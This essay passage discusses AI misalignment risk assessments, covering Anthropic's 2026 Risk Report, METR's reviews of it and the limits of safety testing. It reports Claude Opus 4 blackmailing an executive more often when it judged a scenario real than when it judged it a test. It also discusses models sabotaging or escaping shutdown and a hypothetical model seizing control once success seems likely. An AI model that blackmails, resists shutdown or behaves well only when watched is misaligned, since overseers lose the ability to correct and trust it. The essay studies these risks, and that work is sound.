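Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether misalignment in its models could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently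 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that is reassuring only while they stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the catastrophic risks from the July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

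A weak system may behave well because it has no motive to take control, or because it has one but expects an attempt to fail. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would take control if it expected to succeed, and that such a model behaves perfectly whenever it expects to fail. It would pass any test in which it expected an attempt to fail, so a clean result would leave the chance at 10 per cent. If a test exposed such a model half the time, a clean result would lower the chance to about 5 per cent. Similarly, we learn little about what a chimpanzee would do in a patrol of nine by watching him retreat from the border alone.

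Researchers therefore try to make resistance look safe, for example by suggesting that nobody will notice, but a capable model may not believe them. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The model's stated conclusions may not reflect what it believed, but the difference is large enough to make good behaviour on obvious tests less reassuring.

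Models also have little to gain in these tests. A model that escapes one shutdown at a fictional company gets a little more time, but people could still find and delete it. Tarsney's result matters most when near-absolute power is within reach, which no test can truthfully offer a current model. A model could refuse to blackmail an executive for a few more hours of work and still accept a safe chance to prevent anyone from ever switching it off.

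Bad behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones too. A system that sabotages a shutdown because it can't tell which instruction takes priority may stop doing so once it understands instructions better. Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem to him "pretty well aligned", although he helped run Anthropic's blackmail tests. He remains very worried about alignment in the future. The two opinions are consistent because the models he has been able to test have never had a realistic chance of taking control.
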